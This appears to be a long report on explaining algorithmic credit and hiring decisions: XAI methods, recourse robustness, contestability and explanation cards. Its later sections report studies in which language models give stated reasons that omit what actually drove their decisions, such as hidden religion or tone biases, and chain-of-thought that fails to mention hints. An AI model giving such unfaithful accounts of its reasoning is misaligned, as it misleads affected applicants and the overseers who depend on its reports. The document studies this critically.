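Moshkovitz and colleagues think XAI researchers should have decided what explanation methods should achieve before inventing them. They used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and only 11% as including a study with users. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is too wide to be explained by classification errors.

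They want researchers to define what an explanation is for and who will use it, make claims that an experiment could disprove, and test explanations on the tasks they are supposed to help with. They acknowledge the objection that deep learning methods worked before there was a theory to explain them, and that the theory is still incomplete. They reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improve from year to year, whereas XAI has no comparable measure of progress. This is a good reply as far as consumers are concerned, since a new attribution method can spread widely before anyone tests whether a refused applicant understands its explanations.

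Sarpong and Commey make a more modest proposal, a ten-item checklist on which studies that report attributions would state assumptions such as the reference group and the treatment of missing inputs. A lender could easily keep the same record for its refusals. The record would stop the lender from changing reference groups between applicants, whether by accident or because one answer was more convenient, but it would not show which group was right.

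Better definitions will help most with hidden choices like these. A lender or regulator still has to decide whether an applicant with little money should get the closest change or the cheapest one, and can do so without waiting for those definitions.

### Using a simpler model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead, which would avoid much of the problem. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, accept part of this reasoning. They wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself" and designed their method for models too complex for that. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, write that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems,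 including large language models. It is much easier to build an interpretable model for a loan score based on a few dozen facts.

With an interpretable model, the lender doesn't need to approximate how the model works, so it has little reason to doubt that an explanation is faithful. Artelt and colleagues found that counterfactuals are also easier to compute for some simple models, including decision trees and models in which a given input always pushes the result the same way.

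Even with a simple model, someone still has to choose between answers. The invented lender's model is about as simple as a scoring model can be, yet it produced all the conflicting advice above. Krishna and colleagues also found that methods disagreed on logistic regression, a standard simple model, though they disagreed about as much or more on neural networks.

If the model is simple, the lender can let the applicant choose what to change. It could tell her that she is 40 points short, that each extra year of history is worth 10 points, and that each percentage point of credit use or thousand of income is worth 1. She could then work out which combination suits her. This would not work for a model with hundreds of inputs, which Ribeiro and colleagues say no user could reasonably be expected to follow, even if it were linear. Showing the rule might also be less useful for finding mistakes,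 since participants in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment were worst at spotting wrongful refusals when they saw the exact decision rule.

Whether lenders would accept this depends largely on how much accuracy they would lose. Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same data and reported the share of correct predictions for each:

| Model | Criminal defendants | German loan applicants |
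|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The simple model tied for first place on one data set and came within a percentage point of the best on the other. The loan test covered only 200 applicants, so that point is two people. But Krishna and colleagues needed models to explain and were not trying to find the most accurate one. The models for the defendants also predicted another algorithm's risk score, not whether anyone reoffended, so their results are weak evidence of how well simple models predict what people do.

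Large lenders have far more records and may gain more from complexity. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets, and for a bank with millions of borrowers, even a small improvement in predicting defaults could be worth a lot of money. Most executives in the 2026 survey of banks were open to accepting less transparency for better performance, but the small tests above suggest that they should not assume a less transparent model performs better. A lender can find out by training both kinds of model on its past loans and comparing their predictions with actual repayments.

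## Whether the explanation holds when the consumer acts on it

A refused applicant needs time to make the change that would have led to approval. In the loan example from the paper on explanation cards by Günther and colleagues, a woman needs another $10,000 in her account. She expects to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The counterfactual was true of her at 32, with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000, under the model the bank used at the time. It may no longer hold when she reapplies, because her age and income will have changed along with her balance, and the bank may have a new model.

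### What the applicant assumes

The woman's plan depends on three assumptions, which Günther and colleagues define formally. The model gives applicant x the score f(x) and approves the applicant if the score is at least t. Her current data are x₀, and the counterfactual is x_C.

- Monotonicity means that doing more also works. If $14,000 is enough, so is $16,000. A set of approved cases that includes x_C is monotone in feature j if f(x + λe_j) ≥ t for every x in the set and every λ ≥ 0, where adding λe_j raises feature j by λ and changes nothing else.
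- Stability of the counterfactual means that other small changes in her life don't spoil the result. It requires lower limits l and upper limits u, with l < x_C < u in every feature, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them.
- Stability around the input means that the same advice works for similar people. It requires limits around x₀ such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x between them. The model refuses all these people now and would approve each of them after the same change.

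Under the invented lender's formula, lower credit use always raises the score, so cutting it further than advised also works. But the advised cut, from 55% to 15%, brings the applicant to exactly 600, the pass mark. If her income slips from 45,000 to 44,000 while she pays down her cards, she scores 599 and is refused. Any search for the closest counterfactual tends to have this weakness, because it looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. At 5% credit use she would score 610 and would still qualify if her income fell by 10,000.

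A complex model can break all three assumptions. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can approve people in small, irregular pockets of feature values. In their example, a person who reaches such a pocket by working longer hours leaves it by working even longer. A small change in another feature can also move them out of it, and someone who starts with slightly different hours and increases them by the same amount may miss the pocket.

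Some of these irregularities are reasonable. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment, so a lender could have good grounds for rating them lower. But the applicant can't tell from the advice which kind of model she faces.

Feature attributions can lead to similar mistakes. In a medical example from the explanation cards paper, the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old, so a doctor might conclude that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. But for one patient in the data, the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised the age and kept everything else fixed. Raising the age also changed the SHAP values of other features. Reading SHAP values this way is safe only if the model adds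 up a separate effect for each feature, as the invented lender's formula does, or comes close to doing so for similar people.

### What one explanation reveals about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked how much a customer can learn about a model from an explanation of one decision. They start with F, the set of all models she thinks the bank might be using. Once she knows her own result, she can cross out every model that would have produced a different one, which leaves F_predict. The explanation may let her cross out more, which leaves F_explain. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples S of other people, the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of results than before:

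P(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation satisfies it even if it shows only how the model treats people almost identical to the customer, as long as such people could appear in the sample.

Most counterfactuals are uninformative if the bank's model could be arbitrarily complex. Günther and colleagues prove this for decision trees of any depth and for continuous functions in general. The customer learns what the model would decide about one imaginary person, but it could still decide anything about everyone else. The same counterfactual becomes informative if she knows a limit on the tree's depth, or if she knows a limit on how fast the score can change and the bank reports the counterfactual's score.

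A counterfactual that is certain to be the closest one is informative even for very complex models, because a refused applicant then knows that the model would refuse everyone more similar to her than the counterfactual is. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches by rules of thumb, so it can't guarantee finding the closest one. SHAP values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the bank calculates them exactly. Collecting explanations from other customers doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

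These theorems concern what a customer can rule out with certainty. They don't make the advice false. A woman who changed only her balance, to exactly $14,000, would still get the loan under the same model. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful as rough guides, for example when engineers look for faults, and they leave merely probable conclusions to future research. Lenders' models also rarely behave as erratically as the theorems allow. Still, a lender has to tell the customer something about how the model behaves in cases close to hers, because she can't work it out from the explanation.

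### When the lender changes its model

Suppose the applicant has a credit limit of 10,000 and pays off 4,000 within a month, cutting her credit use to 15%. Meanwhile the lender, worried about defaults, raises its pass mark from 600 to 610. She now scores about 601, including the extra month of credit history, so the lender refuses her again even though she did everything it suggested.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made what they believed was the first attempt to measure how often this happens. They trained a model on one data set and generated recourse recommendations for the people it turned down. They then trained the same kind of model on a changed version of the data and counted how many of those people the new model would still turn down if they followed the recommendations perfectly. One test used a German loan data set before and after another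 researcher corrected it. The table shows the share of recommendations that failed.

| Model | Closest counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | Method limited to changes a person can make | Method using a causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Random forest | 37% | 35% | 96% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 24% | 8% | 13% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | Not reported |
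| Larger neural network | 0% | 0% | No advice found |

The failure rate varied too much for any one figure to be typical. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, more than 96% of the recommendations failed when the two models were logistic regressions, even though both models were about 95% accurate. Fewer than 1% failed when the models were random forests. When the first model used records of students in Jordan and the second used records from Kuwait, at least 30% failed in every case where the software found any recommendations.

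These figures are not reliable forecasts for lenders, because the loan test involved only 900 applicants and a correction to the data, whereas a lender that retrains its model every few months mostly reuses data on the same borrowers. Nobody seems to have published the failure rate for real customers who followed a real lender's advice.

Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice is more likely to fail when it requires a smaller change, although researchers usually count such proximity as a virtue in a counterfactual. A small change leaves the applicant just past the old boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can put her back on the wrong side. For a linear model whose boundary moves by a distance δ, the chance of failure is 1 − e^(−ρδ), where ρ is larger if the recommendations cluster more tightly beyond the old boundary.

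Advice can also fail because other applicants improve. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers a setting with limited places, where the threshold may rise as more people improve their applications and reapply. Its method trains software to anticipate this effect and recommend changes that stay valid for a chosen period, so applicants have time to make them. There was still a trade-off between how feasible the advice was and how reliably it stayed valid.

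*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) describes a subtler problem, using the example of an employer whose software recommends two ways for rejected programmers to improve their chances: earn a master's degree, or be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes applicants more skilled, so later models will probably continue to reward it. Activity on GitHub is easy to fake with tools that post updates every day. If many applicants use such tools, activity no longer indicates skill, and the next model learns to give it no weight.

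König and colleagues therefore advise firms to recommend only changes to things that cause the quality being predicted. In their experiments, a method restricted to such causes worked in a wide range of situations, while ordinary counterfactuals often failed. The causal method in the table above doesn't have this restriction. To follow this advice, a lender would have to know which facts about a borrower cause repayment. Its scoring model can't supply this information because it learns only which facts predict repayment.

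### Advice that survives an update

One remedy is to recommend a larger change. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, an early method that searches for changes that would still work if the model shifted, and tested it on lending and education data. Later methods often look for the closest x′ that a randomly chosen successor to the present model would approve with probability at least p. A higher p usually requires a larger change.

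In the invented example, advice to cut credit use to 5% would still have worked under the new pass mark of 610. But it would have cost the applicant another 1,000, which would have been unnecessary if the lender had not changed the pass mark. If the lender had raised the pass mark to 620, even paying off her cards would have left her score at about 616.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) argues that robust advice has drawbacks besides the extra effort it requires. Possible future models most often give the same decision for applicants who resemble large numbers of approved people, so robust advice pushes everyone towards what the majority does. This leaves people with fewer options and widens the gaps between demographic groups. The paper supports these claims with proofs and 7,020 experimental runs on 39 data sets.

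Ganesh and colleagues trace the problem to the usual definition, which assumes that the firm may pick any successor to its model and that the applicant must prepare for all of them. A firm can usually train many models that predict about equally well. In their experiments, they trained 100 candidates for each update and kept those whose error was close enough. They propose that the firm consider its past advice when choosing its next model from such a group, and they prove that less robust advice is then enough for applicants.

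A lender could adopt this proposal with little loss of accuracy, and it puts some of the burden on the lender, which decides when to change the model. It works best when the lender retrains its model in a steady economy. If a recession makes all the good candidate models stricter, or if managers deliberately raise the pass mark, there may be no model that would approve applicants who followed the old advice.

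### Does the lender owe her the loan?

Greene and colleagues listed the worry about an implied promise among firms' reasons for not explaining decisions. That worry comes from Wachter and colleagues and from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020). Ferrario and Loi (2020) considered what happens if the model changes while the person is still acting on the explanation. None of this work settled what a court would decide.

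The European and American laws and rulings on explanations concern decisions already made, and they don't oblige a lender to approve someone who later fixes the problem. To hold the lender to its explanation, an applicant would probably have to rely on general contract or consumer law, where much could depend on the wording. "To receive the loan, increase your balance to $14,000" sounds much more like an offer than "You would have got the loan with $14,000," which describes the past.

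Some researchers already treat the lender's advice as a commitment. Rawal and colleagues call it a "promise" and consider it critical that the lender approve anyone who follows the advice in full. They argue that failing to do so would harm applicants and the lender's credibility, so their argument is moral and commercial, not legal.

A cautious lawyer would add a warning that the lender's criteria may change. This protects the lender at little cost but leaves the applicant with all the risk. The lender could instead honour its advice for a fixed period, such as six months, by assessing returning applicants under the old rule. It would then make some loans that its new model rates as too risky, but it could estimate the losses in advance and limit them by shortening the period.

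### Using an explanation to dispute the decision

So far the applicant has accepted the refusal and tried to meet the lender's conditions. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs evidence. Two 2026 papers conclude that common explanation methods provide little of it.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' account, a lender wants to refuse people who won't repay. It can't know in advance who they are, so it refuses anyone whose probability of repayment is no higher than some threshold τ. It estimates that probability with a model, using the data it has on file. The lender can err by refusing someone who would have repaid, or by refusing someone whose true data, correctly assessed, would put her above τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call the decision contestable in either case, because the lender has failed by a standard it accepts.

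They then tested whether a customer could prove such an error by comparing an explanation with common sense. One method they considered, Anchors, finds a simple rule that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar people. The table shows the most that a customer can prove with each comparison, even if the customer's common sense is right.

| Explanation | Common-sense rule it might contradict | What the conflict proves |
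|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Two nearly identical people should get the same decision | The model decides some similar case wrongly |
| Anchors | Certain facts are enough to justify approval | The model decides some similar case wrongly |
| LIME | Asking for a larger loan shouldn't improve her chances | The model's estimate is off for some similar case |

The first row shows why this isn't enough. If the model refuses one applicant and approves a nearly identical one who deserves the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong. But the lender can reply that it should have refused the second applicant too. Most models make some mistakes, so proving that one occurred among applicants like her doesn't show that her refusal should be reversed.

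Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way and 40 would approve the applicant. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

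The second kind is an error in her data. She would need to see her record and run the model again with the correct values. The third is information the model didn't use. A student whom software flags for cheating could show her professor earlier drafts, and a loan applicant could show a lender a signed contract for a new job.

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion from particular cases, one of which concerns discrimination. A hiring model might reject a non-white woman who would have got an interview if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex were different. To find this out, she would have to test combinations of characteristics as well as single ones, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations.

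In another case, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would have predicted otherwise if he ate meat. This pattern generally makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him the information he needs to question the prediction, but it helps only if he knows enough medicine to see why it matters.

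Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the software. This would stop the firm from choosing the counterfactual that reveals least. They limit the number of questions because enough answers could expose the model or other people's data, and they admit that case workers cost money.

Huang and Grote want evidence strong enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to reverse the decision. A suspicious counterfactual may well meet the lower standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues agree that it can be a starting point. Common explanations are therefore weak evidence, but an applicant is still better off with one than with nothing.

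Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR may already give Europeans a right to the stronger evidence. Their case is good for a person's own data, which the CJEU treats as a separate right, and for additional information, because Article 22 lets people give their point of view. It is weaker for disagreement among models, where they rely partly on the non-binding recital 71, which asks firms to minimise errors but doesn't mention other models. They concede that training several models and answering every submission could burden lenders, but reply that the right to contest a decision would otherwise mean little.

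### Whether ordinary people understand the advice

Researchers seldom check whether an explanation holds when people act on it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods included any test with users. They ran an online experiment in which 236 people estimated house prices with an AI system's help. One group got no explanation, one got feature importance scores, one got ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, and one got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values.

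In the first round, participants saw a house's details, the AI's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a p-value below 0.05, which the ordinary counterfactual group narrowly missed (p = 0.079) and the importance score group missed by more (p = 0.163).

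In the second round, participants had to predict the AI's price without seeing it, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. In the third round, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between one type of explanation and another, so their data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. The explanations didn't help in the second round, which matters most for a refused applicant because she has to predict how the model will treat her after she changes something. Greater reliance on the AI helped in this experiment because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but it would hurt someone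 who ought to dispute a decision. The participants also had no loan at stake, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how borrowers read a refusal letter.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that firms attach a short text, an explanation card, stating which conclusions the customer can safely draw. Their example uses a decision tree trained on old German loan data. The bank has refused an applicant who has no savings, and it suggests opening a savings account and putting 100 marks in it. The card adds that:

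- the advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account
- her housing and any other loans make no difference
- a new job or a change in the number of people she supports could alter the decision
- the bank gives the same advice to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and savings below 100 marks

The card covers all three of the applicant's assumptions. It also changes the mathematical result, because Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative exactly when it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. The card shows how large the stable region is, so the applicant can see whether ordinary changes in her life would take her outside it.

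The lender would have to do most of this work. Its software has to calculate a stable region for each refused applicant, though templates can then produce the text automatically. If the model is a decision tree, the software can read the region's limits directly from the branches, but with a large random forest the lender would have to verify that the model approves every combination of values inside the region, which is likely to be much harder.

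A software supplier might bear part of the cost. From December 2027, the AI Act will require suppliers of credit scoring and similar high-risk systems to give lenders the information they need to interpret the output. Günther and colleagues suggest that suppliers could meet some of this duty with cards, which lenders could use to write their own explanations for customers. But the Act does not require cards.

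It is unclear whether customers would read these explanations. Günther and colleagues leave user tests to future work, although they cite an earlier experiment in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they covered a region instead of a single point. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, extra detail made people worse at judging a past decision, but a card mainly helps customers plan for the next one.

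The example also leaves out two things an applicant needs. It doesn't cover model updates, so she could meet every condition and a new model could still refuse her. An expiry date would fix this if the lender agreed to honour the advice until then. The card doesn't list the data on file about her either, so it wouldn't help someone like Aisha, whose record contained an error. Both additions would fit in a few lines.

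A lender may also hesitate to send the card because a customer who reads that opening a checking account could make her lose the loan will want to know why, and the lender may not have a good answer. If the stable region is tiny, the lender would in effect be admitting that its advice is nearly useless. It could respond by adopting a simpler model, but not sending the card would be cheaper.

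## Letting a language model write the explanation

A lender that decides to explain a refusal still has to put the explanation into words. SHAP produces a list of numbers, and even the legal experts State and colleagues questioned found these explanations hard to understand. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn those numbers into a few readable paragraphs in seconds.

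The accuracy of those paragraphs depends on where the reasons come from. A lender can let its scoring model make the decision, explain it with SHAP or a counterfactual, and use the language model only to put that explanation into words. The lender can then check the text against that explanation. It can also let the language model make the decision and then ask it for reasons. Chatbots can similarly show users a summary of the reasoning behind an answer. In both of these cases the language model is explaining itself, and there is nothing comparable to check the text against.

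### Turning SHAP values into a story

Older software wrote explanations by filling in templates. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the size of a loan "is the most important feature and has a positive influence on the prediction". Similar clauses then describe the next four features. The text is dull, but a template can't add a fact that nobody put into it.

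In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's data and SHAP values and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. In one survey, 66 members of the public found the stories convincing in 93% of cases, and in another, 36 data scientists found them convincing in 78%. Of the data scientists, 83% said they would probably use the stories to explain predictions to a general audience.

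In a separate test, 68 people played bank employees and answered questions about credit assessments, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Correct with the story | Correct with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reasons for this assessment? | 84% | 34% |
| How would changes in two features probably affect the decision? | 65% | 49% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 68% | 62% |
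| Would you grant the credit? (same answer as the model) | 44% | 44% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The second question is the most useful one for a refused applicant, but about a third of the people who read a story got it wrong. The test compared stories only with charts, so a few template sentences might have worked just as well.

In one of the sample stories, GPT-4 wrote that a refused loan applicant lived in his own house and had significant savings, when in fact he rented his home and had less than 100 marks saved. Asking people whether a story is convincing won't catch such mistakes. People's trust in the AI is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood charts better, and trusted the AI more, when a language model had added text. But *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even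 Aware?* (2025) found that people who understood the charts better trusted the models less, which was right because the models were biased.

### Plausible falsehoods

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tested the accuracy of explanations written by four language models. The models gave the right direction for at least 96% of the features they described, about as often as human writers did. The researchers then reversed every direction in the SHAP tables, so that scoring goals, for example, reduced a football team's chance of an award. The models should have reported the reversed directions, but they changed between 15% and 31% of them back to the sensible version.

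A scoring model can learn patterns that look just as odd, and a language model may hide them by writing what a reader would expect. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found that this happens with real SHAP values. They had five language models each explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education, using the three most important features for each decision.

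| Language model | Direction correct, all decisions | Direction correct, German loans | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% | 72.5% |

On the German loans, GPT-4o mini reversed an average of more than one of the three features per explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this kind of mistake in at most 6% of explanations. The more expensive models were more accurate, so a lender that wants to save money on millions of letters has a reason to choose a less accurate model.

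In 86% of the reversals, the language model listed a factor that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the loan data, for instance, having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed the letter might open an account and lower her score.

Some mistakes arose because the language model had to justify a refusal with facts that didn't support one. The prompt listed the three features with the largest effect, and for a third of the students all three counted towards passing. Two of the models then told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. The prompt partly caused this, and a lender could instead list the features that counted against the person. GPT-4o mini also changed facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had few.

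These errors affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini usually described it as a weakness. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no gaps like this in accuracy. But when the prompt included the race of rejected law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of the non-white applicants that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of the white ones. This statement took up part of a 250-word limit, leaving less room for facts about the applicant. Leaving race out of the prompt mostly solved this problem, but leaving out sex would not have corrected the errors about work experience.

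### Checking the text before it goes out

A lender can catch many of these errors automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 explanations, 30 of which contained at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the order, direction and value that each text gave for every feature, and a simple program compared these with the SHAP table. Claude then rewrote the faulty texts. Six still had errors after one rewrite and three after two. When they added a step to make the prose flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five data sets.

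The check covers only what is in the SHAP table. Researchers often ask the language model to add a reason why a feature might matter, for example that a short employment history suggests an unstable income. The bank's scoring model contains no such reason, and perhaps nobody at the bank believes it. Górski wanted lenders to justify their decisions as well as describe them, but a justification from a language model would commit the bank to an argument it never made. It is safest to leave such reasons out, although they help the text read like a story.

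No regulator appears to have published a view on refusal notices written by language models. The closest guidance is a footnote in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular, which warned lenders that after-the-fact methods for explaining a model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The circular is no longer in effect, but a letter that gives a favourable fact as the reason for a refusal would still break both the American rule on accurate reasons and the CJEU's standard, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

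An American lender has little to gain from taking this risk, since a short list of reason codes already satisfies the law. A European lender has more to gain because the customer must be able to understand its explanation. The lender could probably produce accurate letters at scale with a good model, an automatic check and a fixed list of permitted facts, though any errors in the SHAP values would carry over into the letters.

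### When the language model makes the decision

An employer can also give a language model a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate and why. The model nearly always gives a sensible answer. Researchers test whether the stated reasons are the real ones by changing the input and checking whether the decision changes.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models acting as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions staff. Software made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers looked for differences that significantly shifted decisions but that the models gave as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

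Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem and the approval described it as a minor one. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points without giving this as a reason, so an applicant refused for writing informally would have been given another reason, such as her debts.

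The applications were synthetic, and the effects were small enough that most decisions would have been the same either way. Some of the hidden factors might also be legitimate. But a person who suspects discrimination needs to know about the kind of influence these explanations left out.

Other evidence is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 language models to make and explain decisions, for example whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five other language models then predicted each decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure is:

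gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation removes every error, and a gain of 0 means it doesn't help. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.3. All 18 models had gains between 0.11 and 0.37. But explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

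In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Both sets of results can be true. An explanation that names an applicant's debts helps predict most decisions about people like her, even if it omits a small preference for some religions. The researchers disagree more about whether a language model can know its own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its decision, without access to how it decided. Yet Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model that gave the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have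 some self-knowledge, though not enough for an applicant to rely on.

Language models can also suggest counterfactuals for their own decisions, and these are as easy to test as any others. An employer could therefore test each suggestion before passing it on to a candidate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often suggested a change that did reverse their decision, with the rate 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in size.

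### Counterfactuals for prompts

Another approach looks for the part of the prompt that led to the output, instead of relying on the model's own explanation. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), Goethals, Provost and Sedoc adapt counterfactual explanations to software that writes text. Such software rarely gives a simple yes or no, so they add a classifier that decides whether the text has some characteristic, such as a hostile tone. They then replace words or sentences in the prompt with underscores, which show the model that text is missing. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, they measure how often the characteristic appears across multiple runs.

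Suppose a letting agency uses a chatbot to answer enquiries. It runs one woman's message through the chatbot 100 times, and a classifier finds that 70 of the replies are discouraging. The agency then hides the sentence in which she mentions housing benefit and runs the message another 100 times. If only 20 replies are now discouraging, the agency has good evidence that the sentence was responsible, whatever reason the chatbot gives.

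Goethals and colleagues tried the method on political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, not on decisions about consumers. They suggest that the AI Act's right to an explanation could cover why a system produced an undesirable output for a particular person. The woman couldn't run the test herself, because the full prompt would include the agency's instructions. The quality of the result would also be limited by the accuracy of the classifier.

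*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) favours having experts verify what complex systems produce over trying to explain the systems afterwards. Expert verification could stop a bad system from reaching customers, but it wouldn't tell a refused applicant which figure to dispute.

### Summaries of reasoning

Many chatbots now work through a problem in text before they answer, and some show the user a summary of this text. The summary looks like an explanation, but it can be accurate only if the text mentions what determined the answer and the summary keeps that information.

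Researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

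In a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users did. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same texts gave results up to 13 points apart, but the gap between reasoning and answers is far larger than that. Consumers may also see summaries of the reasoning, which are separate from the final answers, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them.

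When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as reasons for not showing users the full text. The competitive concern was that rivals could train their own models on it. For safety, OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it did not train the model to make that text acceptable to users, and therefore did not want them to see it. The company did not say how much weight it gave each reason.

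Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but warned that it might not reflect how the model reached its answers and could help people get around the model's safeguards. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began summarising the longer reasoning. It told developers that this prevented misuse, which could mean either dangerous requests or copying by competitors.

### Explanations or text that looks like them

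So far, language models have mainly made it common to see text that resembles an explanation. A chatbot's reasoning summary is about its answer to a question, and most such answers are not decisions about the user. Few British financial firms expect to let AI agents approve outcomes for customers soon, so a bank chatbot that talks to a refused applicant may have had no part in the decision.

She can also paste her refusal letter into a general chatbot and ask what it means. The chatbot can explain what a debt-to-income ratio is and how to order her credit report, which is especially helpful if the letter contains only reason codes. But if she asks why the bank refused her, the chatbot can only guess, because it has access to neither the bank's model nor the data in her file. The guess may be more detailed and fluent than the bank's letter, but she can't tell which parts are true unless the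 bank gives her the figures.

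## What an explanation exposes the firm to

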